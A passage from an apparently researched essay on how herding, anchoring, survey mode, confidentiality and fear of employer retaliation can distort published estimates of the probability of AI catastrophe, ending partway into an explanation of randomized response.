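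Copying can also make a group look more certain than it should be. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* cites Francis Galton's finding that the median of 784 farmers' guesses at the weight of an ox was more accurate than any single guess. But people who learn what others guessed typically move towards the most common answers. If those answers are wrong, the group ends up agreeing on a number that may be far from the truth.

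### Hiding other people's forecasts

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how seeing other people's numbers affects forecasts, using Estimize, a website where financial analysts, other professionals and students predict companies' quarterly earnings. Users could normally see the current average and everyone else's forecasts before entering their own. In 2015 Estimize hid both from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. Da and Huang matched each resulting blind forecast with one that another user had made within 24 hours with both visible.

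Users who could see other forecasts were slightly more accurate individually, but the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If the two averages were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 40 chance of the blind average being closer at least 62 times.

The individual and group results are compatible because the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity. Diversity here means the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the group's average. In the invented example below, a company earns 10 cents a share. Four people forecast its earnings without seeing anyone else's number, then see an early forecast of 12 cents and move halfway towards it.

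| | Forecasts (cents) | Group's average | Members' average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 11 | 36 | 35 | 1 |
| After moving | 8, 10, 12, 16 | 11.5 | 11 | 8.75 | 2.25 |

The members' forecasts get much better, but they lose even more diversity, so the group's average gets worse.

Once the blind users had entered their forecasts, they could see everyone else's and revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two, and tied for one. This convinced Estimize to hide other people's forecasts from all users until they had entered their own, starting in November 2015. Estimize's average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's in 57% of cases before the experiments and in 64% in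 the year after the change.

Well-known users made the problem worse. When the page showed forecasts from the people whom others looked up most, users gave less weight to their own knowledge. Yet these influential users were no more accurate than anyone else, and their early mistakes tended to remain in the final average.

For p(doom), this suggests that a researcher who wants the best personal estimate should look at colleagues' estimates, while an organizer who wants a good average should collect estimates before participants see one another's. The experiment can't show how much an organizer of p(doom) estimates would gain, because earnings are soon known and Estimize awards points for accuracy. It also hid numbers rather than identities, so it doesn't show whether people forecast differently under their own names.

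### When seeing other estimates helps

Other experiments have found that groups can improve when members see each other's estimates. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* describes one in which people revised their answers after seeing those of their neighbors in a network. When everyone had the same number of neighbors, both their individual answers and the group's average became more accurate. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports that groups were more likely to get worse when a few central people had outsized influence.

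If all forecasters moved the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, that average would not change. It can improve only if they move by different amounts, for example because those who are badly wrong are less confident and move further. But less accurate forecasters aren't always less confident. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that people made their predictions worse after learning how confident others were.

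In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain why such studies disagree. They found that the effect of network structure depends on how the initial estimates were distributed.

In a hypothetical group of ten, nine people put p(doom) at 5% and one puts it at 95%, so the average is 14%. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the average stays at 14%. If everyone instead moves halfway towards one person who holds 5%, it falls to 9.5%, and if that person holds 95%, it rises to 54.5%. Surveys of AI researchers also show many low answers and a few very high ones, so their average could depend heavily on which researcher becomes famous.

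### Months of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute encouraged participants to influence each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first entered forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts, before the tournament brought the two types together. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, and the institute offered money for persuading others.

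Few people changed their minds. The final medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, an eightfold difference. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, reports that the organizers had expected argument to bring the forecasts closer together. Participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most, including the one about extinction from AI.

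Hidden identities may be part of the explanation. One participant recalled never forming a connection with the team because the others were "just a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". This is one person's recollection, and "mostly" suggests that some members were recognizable, but people on that team generally didn't argue under their real names. They therefore had little reason to fear one another's disapproval or defer to one another's reputations.

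Participants' comments under the institute's announcement suggest that they also had little of the contact that changes minds. They argued in written threads, and one remembered usually waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. Another wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. A third blamed team identities for "tribal stubbornness". According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people who might have persuaded the other side, or been persuaded, had left.

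The institute also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. A superforecaster could therefore earn a bonus for predicting the experts' higher forecasts without raising their own. In an ordinary survey, respondents give only their own estimate, so they have to change it if they want to show awareness of other people's views.

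Some of the disagreement may also have been too general for arguments about AI to resolve, since participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons as well. In a follow-up in spring 2023, AI skeptics and people concerned about AI gave much closer estimates on a broader question. The median probability of AI causing a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was apparently about how soon things would go wrong and how badly.

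The lasting gap between the two types does not rule out herding within each type. If superforecasters moved towards other superforecasters, and experts towards other experts, each type would become more uniform while the gap between them stayed the same. Something like this happened on one puzzle in the malware study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues. About 42% of the experts had also attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' errors may therefore correlate strongly, in which case 89 experts could provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

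It isn't clear that either the experts or the superforecasters should have moved toward the other group's estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 38 short-term questions with answers by the middle of 2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. Neither group's record gives the other good reason to adopt its estimate, though accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over the rest of the century.

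### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Hinton gave his two numbers, above 50% and 10–20%, in 2024 and explained why he usually keeps the higher one to himself: "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". The higher number is an independent impression, which is what a person concludes from the evidence and arguments without giving weight to other people's conclusions. The lower is an all-things-considered estimate, in which those conclusions count as further evidence.

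Hinton's two estimates, above 50% and 10–20%, are at least 30 percentage points apart, a larger gap than most audience effects on such estimates, and he gave both to the same audience within a few sentences. His explanation fits informational influence, because disagreement from well-informed colleagues is a good reason to doubt one's own estimate. But "I don't say that" could also mean that he finds it awkward to be the most alarmed person in the room. One way to tell would be to ask which number he would use to make an important decision in private. If he would use the lower one, he has learned from his colleagues rather than only being polite to them.

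The 10–20% and 10% that Hinton gave on television in August and September 2026 look like all-things-considered estimates, though neither is labelled that way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds economic scenarios around published estimates, lists him at about 50%. A reader who saw both the television figures and the paper's could easily conclude that Hinton had become much less worried, or that he gives economists and television viewers different estimates.

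Averaging independent impressions together with estimates already adjusted for other people's views counts some views twice. Take five researchers whose independent impressions are 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, with an average of 18%. The survey's average can change without any new evidence. If the first researcher gives all five views equal weight and reports 18%, while the others report their own impressions, the average falls to 11.6%, because the four colleagues' views count once in their own answers and again in the first researcher's. If the first researcher is famous and still reports 50%, but the other four move halfway towards that number, they each report 30% and the average rises to 34%.

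A survey can avoid counting the same opinions twice by asking each person for both an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate, which takes other people's views into account. The organizer would average only the independent impressions, and would compare the two sets to see how much people defer to others and in which direction. Individuals would still be right to act on their all-things-considered estimates. Independent impressions are never perfectly independent, because someone who has heard colleagues say 10% for years can't work out what they would have thought in isolation. But even a rough separation would have shown that Hinton's 10–20% already included the opinions of people who may have been answering the same survey.

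### Whether "10%" has become an anchor

Psychologists call a number an anchor if considering it pulls people's estimates towards it, even when the number is uninformative. Published p(doom) figures are now hard to avoid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering in September that leading researchers routinely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at figures such as 10% or 20%. Many of those people presumably had no estimate of their own before they saw these figures.

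The tournament's background material on AI gave participants seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and had not wanted to go above it.

But the evidence is weak. Superforecasters saw the same list and still gave a median of 0.38%, less than a tenth of the list's most common entry. Answers also cluster at 5% and 10% because people like round numbers, and they would probably do so even if nobody had ever published a p(doom). The million-fold drop in the public's estimates is also inconclusive, because the examples and the answer format changed at the same time.

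No study appears to have tested whether published estimates act as anchors for p(doom). A simple experiment would randomly assign researchers to see either Hinton's estimate of 10–20% or nothing before giving their own. If the researchers who saw his estimate gave answers closer to it, they might have been reasonably deferring to an expert. To test for this, a third group could see the same range in an unrelated sentence, such as one about the share of conference papers that reviewers accept. If their answers shifted as much as the first group's, the number itself would be responsible rather than respect for Hinton.

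## Interviewers, telephones and web forms

A telephone pollster can promise never to publish respondents' names, which protects them from employers and newspaper readers. But they still have to say their answers aloud to an interviewer, a stranger who may react with a pause or a change of tone. A web form removes this listener, even if the survey's organizers can still find out who wrote what.

A mode effect is a difference in survey answers caused by the way people are asked. *The Interdependence of Determinants* (2007), a paper on surveys of racial attitudes, argues that people shade their answers only if they have a clear idea of which answer is desirable. Someone who gets a call about AI usually can't tell what the interviewer thinks of it, so they may not know which way to shade their answers. An AI researcher interviewed in person by someone from a well-known safety organization can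 make a good guess at the interviewer's views.

### Graduates and their grades

The most convincing studies assign people to a survey mode at random and then check their answers against records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, did both with recent university graduates, who either spoke to an interviewer by telephone, answered a recorded voice by telephone, or filled in a web form. The questions included sensitive ones about academic performance, and the researchers could check those answers against the university's files. Graduates reported sensitive information most often and most accurately on the web, less so to the recorded voice, and least to a live interviewer.

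Without the records, a higher rate of admitted failures on the web could have meant either that web respondents were more honest or that weaker students were more willing to fill in a web form. Suppose that 40% of the graduates assigned to the web once failed a course, but only 36% of those who respond did, and only 30% of respondents admit it. The survey's figure is then ten percentage points too low, four because of who responded and six because of misreporting.

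A companion paper, *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, examined both kinds of error using the alumni records. Some graduates dropped out when the survey moved them from a first telephone call to the web or the recorded voice. These dropouts caused relatively large errors, which in some cases offset the gain in accuracy from removing the interviewer.

The kind of form people fill in seems to matter much less than whether an interviewer asks the questions. Tourangeau and Yan's review of sensitive questions found little difference between paper and computer questionnaires when people completed them by themselves. A p(doom) survey would therefore probably get similar answers on paper and on the web, but an interview might get different ones.

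### Which opinions changed on the telephone

A p(doom) is closer to an opinion than to a remembered fact such as a grade. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) tested many opinions at once. In the summer of 2014, the center randomly assigned members of its online panel to answer 60 questions either on the web or to a telephone interviewer, and 3,003 took part. The two groups' answers differed by a median of five percentage points and by 18 at most.

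| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with own family life | 62% | 44% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Very unfavorable opinion of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
| US should be less involved in the Israeli-Palestinian dispute | 37% | 45% |
| Greater US involvement in the global economy is a bad thing | 34% | 39% |
| Worry a lot about technology invading privacy | 22% | 26% |
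| Anti-terrorism policies have gone too far in restricting civil liberties | 50% | 51% |

People described their own lives more warmly, and politicians less harshly, to an interviewer than on a web form. The difference for Clinton came from Republicans and people who leaned Republican. Among them, 53% chose "very unfavorable" on the web, compared with 36% on the telephone. Democrats' unfavorable ratings were the same in both modes. The center suggests that respondents may pick answers less likely to make the conversation uncomfortable.

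Worry about technology and privacy is the item in the table most like worry about AI, and its four-point difference was too small to rule out chance. Answers about personal happiness, trust in other people and whether morality requires belief in God didn't change reliably either. A question can be personal or controversial without producing a mode effect, so we can't assume that a question about p(doom) would produce one.

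An interviewer can also shift different groups' answers in opposite directions. On the telephone, 50% of White respondents said that Black people face a lot of discrimination, compared with 37% on the web. Among Black respondents, 71% said so on the telephone, compared with 86% on the web. The share for all respondents was ten points higher on the telephone, which hides the drop among Black respondents. An average across company employees and safety researchers could hide opposing shifts in the same way.

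When people rated Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 45% of telephone respondents chose a number between 34 and 66, compared with 36% on the web. If interviewed AI researchers also avoid answers that sound extreme, they might move towards a p(doom) that sounds moderate. That number is probably closer to 5% or 10% than to 50%, which is itself alarming.

People may also answer more hastily when an interviewer is waiting. Respondents reported almost identical numbers of doctor's visits by telephone and on the web, but 15% of those on the telephone said they had estimated the number from a general impression, compared with 7% on the web. Interviewers read that option out last, which may have made it easier to choose. Even so, a researcher who has never thought about their p(doom) has more reason to give a quick round number on the telephone than on a web form, where they can take their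 time.

A typical mode effect could matter a lot or not at all, depending on how people summarize the answers. If interviews had taken five points off the share of researchers giving at least 10% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median would probably have stayed at 5%, but a five-point increase would have doubled it to 10%.

Pew Research Center had no records to show which answers were right. It notes that self-administered surveys have generally been more accurate where the truth is known, but this doesn't show that people's web answers about Clinton were closer to what they felt. The two groups of respondents also differed despite random assignment. Of those who answered on the web, 40% used social networks several times a day, compared with 30% of those who answered by telephone. Panel members who had ignored all previous surveys were more likely to respond to a call.

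### Why polls on AI disagree

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026, after public warnings from Jacob Coxon and other industry employees. Hendrix (2026) collected the exact wording of several polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, including four that took place within three weeks of each other.

| Poll | Dates | How people answered | Answer counted | Share |
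|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | Online | Companies should stop or slow down AI development | 55% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Online or by telephone | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | Online | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | By telephone, to a live interviewer | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI | 77% |

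Live interviewers may not explain the 22-point gap between the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls, even though Quinnipiac uses live callers and YouGov, the CBS News pollster, does not. The gap is larger than any of the 60 differences in Pew Research Center's experiment, and the two polls asked different questions. Only Quinnipiac attached a safety condition to the options of stopping and slowing down. Someone who opposes a general slowdown may still want companies to wait for a safety test.

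YouGov's two polls differed by 16 points although both were online. This may be partly because people can think AI is advancing too quickly without wanting companies to do anything about it. The Economist's figure also covers only registered voters, while the CBS News figure covers all adults.

The AP-NORC poll surveyed people online and by telephone, as Labow (2026) notes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Comparing the two groups would isolate the effect of an interviewer only if the pollster had assigned people to them at random. People who prefer the telephone may use technology less and have different opinions about it.

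Answers to questions about extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents in an online poll by Public First for Politico saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. In an earlier poll, only 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

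The same person could contribute to all three results. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% might be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad, and might call the risk moderate, but would still say that extinction was unlikely. None of these answers can be converted into a probability. People would answer the three questions differently even if every pollster used the same web form.

The answer options can change which poll looks gloomier. Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup (2026) asked about society in general and also let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that poll, 52% took the middle option, so only 39% chose more harm and at most 9% chose more good. Among people who took a side, about 61% expected more harm in Quinnipiac's poll and at least 81% did in Gallup's.

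Survey mode may become more important as opinions on AI divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. In Pew Research Center's experiment, people softened their ratings of politicians most when the politician belonged to the other party. A conservative who assumes the caller is worried about AI, or a liberal who assumes the caller is not, might soften their answer too. None of the autumn polls appears to have tested this by randomly assigning people to telephone or web.

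### AI systems as interviewers

An AI system can ask follow-up questions as a human interviewer would, without a person listening. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI systems that interview people by voice, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where respondents may want to make a good impression on a human. The suggestion is reasonable, but experiments so far have mostly measured other things.

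*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes telephone surveys in which an AI interviewer asked about subjects including personal finances, crime and violence. In follow-up surveys, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing such subjects with an AI as with a human. But nobody in the first survey and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI, so most of this majority were equally comfortable with both. People who are equally comfortable have no obvious reason to reveal more to the AI. Stated comfort may also be a poor guide to what people would disclose.

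Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, ran a randomized experiment in which 41 university students were interviewed by text chat about getting help with their studies. About half chatted with a trained human interviewer and the rest with an AI system, and all the students knew which they were chatting with. The AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview and got about 65% more text. Coders who rated the answers found no difference in how specific they were, though the sample was too small to rule out a fairly large one.

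The study did not measure whether students revealed more sensitive information to the AI, and Guven and colleagues acknowledge that knowing who was asking could have changed what students disclosed. Students used the chat's skip button 22 times, all with the AI, on about 3% of its questions. At that rate, the human interviewers would have had about ten skips, but they had none. Students may have felt less rude refusing a machine, or they may have found the AI's extra questions more tedious. The skips could also have come from only a few students.

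If people do find it easier to refuse a machine's questions, an AI interviewer might get fewer made-up estimates of p(doom) but more refusals. The average of the remaining answers could then be further from the group's true average, even if every answer was more honest.

An AI interviewer may also add an audience that a human interviewer would not. Guven and colleagues ran a small model on their own equipment, partly because using a commercial model means sending the interviews to an outside company. They found that most earlier studies had used versions of ChatGPT. An OpenAI employee who gave a p(doom) to a ChatGPT interviewer would be sending it to a server run by their employer.

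## Promises of confidentiality and the risk of being identified

Most surveys open with a paragraph about privacy, which is meant to persuade people to take part and to answer honestly. The evidence that it persuades people to take part is weak. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that stronger promises did not improve response in general, though they improved it slightly when the questions were sensitive.

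The census is an example of a survey that few people find sensitive. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census forms to a sample of 30,000 US households and printed one of two confidentiality assurances prominently on each. Which assurance people received made no significant difference to the return rate. Telling people that they had to answer did make a difference, but surveys of AI researchers are voluntary.

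Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found in 1992 that elaborate assurances of confidentiality could also alarm people and make them less willing to take part, presumably because a long passage about data protection leads them to expect questions that are risky to answer. AI Impacts' 2022 warning about lawful orders from public authorities was honest, but it may have made some respondents worry about what they would be asked.

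In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues told people how likely it was that someone could identify them. One study asked whether they would take part in hypothetical surveys, and another measured participation in a real mail survey. Information about the risk alone had little effect, but people were less willing to take part when the description also explained what harm could follow. Employees of AI companies can probably imagine the harm even if a survey doesn't describe it.

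It is less clear that promises change people's answers. In an interview study, Singer promised some people absolute confidentiality. The questions people skipped most often were all about behavior rather than attitudes, and people given this promise skipped them less. But the promise had no large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers. A p(doom) is closer to an attitude than to a behavior, which is a reason to expect little from a promise alone. However, stating a p(doom) might put someone's job at risk, which is true of few attitudes that interviewers ask about.

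### Students who had cheated

Confidentiality and anonymity can produce very different answers when the truth is embarrassing. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent information about whether 79 of them had cheated. Of the students who had cheated, 25% admitted it when the questionnaire was confidential and 74% when it was anonymous. Even with only 20 cheaters in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

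The students in the confidential group were promised that nobody would disclose their answers, but most of the cheaters among them still lied. They may have doubted the promise, or they may have minded the researchers knowing. Most surveys of AI researchers are confidential rather than anonymous, so this result suggests that they may not capture the probabilities respondents privately hold.

But the gap of 49 percentage points is in the share of people who confessed, not in anyone's estimate, and many AI researchers have nothing to hide.

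Ong and Weiss also told some students that a behavior was common and others that it was rare, but this had no effect on their answers. Telling AI researchers that many of their colleagues are worried might not make them more candid either, and it could influence their estimates.

### When anonymity makes people careless

When anonymous respondents admit to more bad behavior, that alone does not show that their answers are more accurate. Researchers often conclude that anonymity made the respondents more honest, an inference Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues objected to in 2012. Respondents who tick boxes without reading them will also admit to bad behavior, including things they never did.

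In three studies, Lelkes and colleagues had college students answer questions either completely anonymously or in a way that let the researchers identify them. Complete anonymity sometimes increased reports of undesirable traits and behavior, but it consistently reduced accuracy on the questions whose answers the researchers could check. It also increased satisficing, which means giving answers just good enough to get through the questions, such as choosing the same point on every scale.

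The two sets of results are compatible. Ong and Weiss reported admissions among students who had cheated, who could remember cheating without effort and needed only the nerve to admit it. Effort matters more when people have to work out the answer. To give a considered p(doom), a researcher has to think about when powerful AI might arrive, whether people could control it and what would happen if they couldn't. Nobody will ask anonymous respondents to defend their answers, so some will enter a number like 10% without thinking it through.

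Carelessness harms individual answers more than their average. Suppose researchers filling in a confidential form all lower their estimates by five percentage points and make random errors of about five points. On an anonymous form they don't lower their estimates, but they think less and make random errors of about 15 points. A typical individual answer is then off by about seven points on the confidential form and 15 on the anonymous one. However, averaging 400 answers shrinks the random error to a twentieth of its size. The average of the confidential answers is still about five points too low, while the average of the anonymous ones is typically off by less than one point.

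Careless errors cancel out in an average only if they point in different directions. People who haven't thought about a probability often say 50% to mean that they have no idea. If considered estimates average 10%, and a fifth of the anonymous respondents enter 50% to finish quickly, the average rises to 18%. Someone comparing this with a lower public average might wrongly conclude that researchers hide their fears in public. Lelkes and colleagues did not study probabilities, so we don't know how carefully anonymous respondents estimate p(doom).

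### Sixty people and 36 descriptions

A promise of anonymity reassures only respondents who believe it. Stephen Clark of Vassar College describes respondents who remain reluctant because they expect at least the people running the survey to know their answers, or because they doubt the promise is genuine. Clark adds that these fears are sometimes justified.

Even sincere organizers can expose people by publishing too much detail. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released the hospital records of state employees without their names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the governor lived, and compared it with the records. Six people on the list had the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify his hospital record.

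Sweeney proposed a standard called k-anonymity. A published table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it matches at least k people. If k is 5, somebody who knows a colleague's job, age and employer still finds at least five rows that could be the colleague's.

AI safety surveys can easily fail this standard. Suppose that 60 people answer, and that the published data give each person's employer (one of four), role (one of three) and seniority (one of three). There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible profiles, so each has fewer than two people on average. If every profile is equally likely, about 11 people would by chance have a profile that no one else shares. About 19 more would share a profile with only one other person, which gives them little protection because each of the two can rule out their own answer and identify the other's.

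In practice, staff are not spread evenly across companies and roles. The largest company might have a dozen junior engineers, who would be fairly safe from being identified, but the smallest might have only one senior safety researcher. People with the rarest profiles are often well known, and colleagues and journalists would most like to find their p(doom) estimates.

If the organizers leave out the employer, nine profiles remain, with almost seven people in each on average. But k-anonymity depends on the smallest group, and by chance one or two of the nine would probably still have fewer than five people. Leaving out seniority as well gives three groups of about 20. Without the employer, though, readers can't see whether one company's employees are more worried than another's, which may have been the reason for the survey.

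An outsider who finds a unique profile in the survey data may still not know whose it is. If a company has 30 mid-level engineers and only one took the survey, the outsider can't tell which of the 30 it was. This protection disappears if the outsider knows who took part, as often happens in a small field where people talk about the surveys they have taken.

Results for groups of five or more can also reveal individual answers. If all five senior safety researchers at a company gave at least 30%, a manager who reads the table learns that each of them did, without knowing which row is whose. Averages can reveal answers too. Suppose the organizers publish a mean of 20% for six people at a company, and later a mean of 14% for the same people without the chief scientist. The six estimates add up to 120 and the remaining five to 70, so the chief scientist said 50%.

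An unusual estimate or a revealing comment can also identify a respondent, as it can on a small Delphi panel. AI researchers post a lot under their own names, so if a comment repeats a favorite phrase from a post on X, an online search may identify who wrote it. Anyone who finds the match can then see that person's other answers in the same row of data. Organizers can avoid much of this risk by publishing ranges such as "50% or more" and by separating comments from each person's other answers.

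### Equity and jobs

People at AI companies have reasons to worry about being identified. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked almost $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

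In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which objected to broad confidentiality agreements. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, senior executives and many of their staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name. Speaking up may have become safer in the meantime, but the later text also has the support of company leaders, while the earlier one accused the companies of silencing people.

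Several employees have lost their jobs after raising concerns, though the reasons are in dispute. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI sued in June 2026, claiming that the company fired him for raising concerns. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he had repeatedly warned about safety and discriminatory bias in the chatbot Grok. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody could prove that this firing was retaliation, and that the remaining staff notice it.

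The case most directly related to p(doom) is that of Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI researcher. On September 10, 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Balesni posted that AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans". On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) identifies them as Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all of whom had recently posted about AI safety. Korbak had written on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

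The three fired researchers said that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization investigating a security incident. Neither explanation involves a probability estimate. Other OpenAI employees had spoken about extinction in the same week, and the company's chief scientist had signed the July statement, so Balesni's number alone is unlikely to have got him fired.

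The apparent reason for the dismissals may still matter more than the true one to a colleague deciding what to write on a survey form. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement.

### What the law protects in late 2026

The United States appears to have no federal law that specifically protects AI company employees who warn about danger. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private-sector workers generally have protection only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and building a risky AI system usually isn't illegal. Most state laws have the same limit.

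The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would change this by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee whose company retaliates could get the job back and double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. That month, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats were still asking OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers voluntarily, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

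California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, protects people who disclose a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, which would include a risk of extinction. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. It now covers people whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, which may leave out someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining.

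Whistleblower laws would do little to protect an employee who gives a journalist a p(doom). The Senate bill covers warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own superiors, but not statements on podcasts or in surveys. A general estimate, such as a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, may not count as a specific danger either, because it doesn't concern a particular system or decision. An employee who states one in public must rely mostly on the employer's tolerance.

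### Fear and its effect on the number

There is good evidence that some employees fear being identified. Six people signed the 2024 letter anonymously, and staff who talked to Axios in November 2026 about unreleased models also withheld their names. This doesn't show that anyone gave a false probability. The six anonymous signatories endorsed the same text as the seven who gave their names.

People who fear being identified can also decline to answer, so fear may affect who responds more than the estimates they give. That could explain why so few industry researchers took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though they may just have been too busy.

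A non-disparagement agreement doesn't clearly affect the p(doom) someone gives publicly either. It stops a former employee from criticizing the company, but not from saying that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone. Explaining that estimate would be harder, because an interviewer would probably ask next about the speaker's former employer, and a person who can't answer may prefer not to give a number at all.

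The dismissals at OpenAI could have served as a natural experiment if someone had collected anonymous and named estimates from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 and again in late October, but nobody appears to have done so. If fear lowers public estimates, the gap between anonymous and named answers should have grown at OpenAI and changed less at Anthropic. Fewer OpenAI employees might also have been willing to give a named estimate, even if those who still gave one did not change their figures.

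## Randomized response and list experiments tested against known truth

Randomized response and list experiments are meant to protect even respondents who don't trust a promise of anonymity, because nobody, including the researcher, should be able to tell what an individual answer means. Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965.

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers about the statement "I put the chance of AI-caused extinction this century above 10%". Each respondent privately draws a card. With probability q the card shows this statement, and otherwise it shows the opposite, that the chance is 10% or less. The respondent answers "yes" or "no" without revealing the card. If π is the true share of researchers above 10%, the share who answer "yes" is

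λ = qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)

The organizers know q and observe λ, so they can solve for the true share:

π = (λ + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

If q is 0.75 and 40% of respondents say "yes", the true share is 0.15/0.5, or 30%.

The cards add noise to the estimate. With 500 respondents and a true share of 30%, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The 500 answers are therefore about as informative as 110 honest direct ones.

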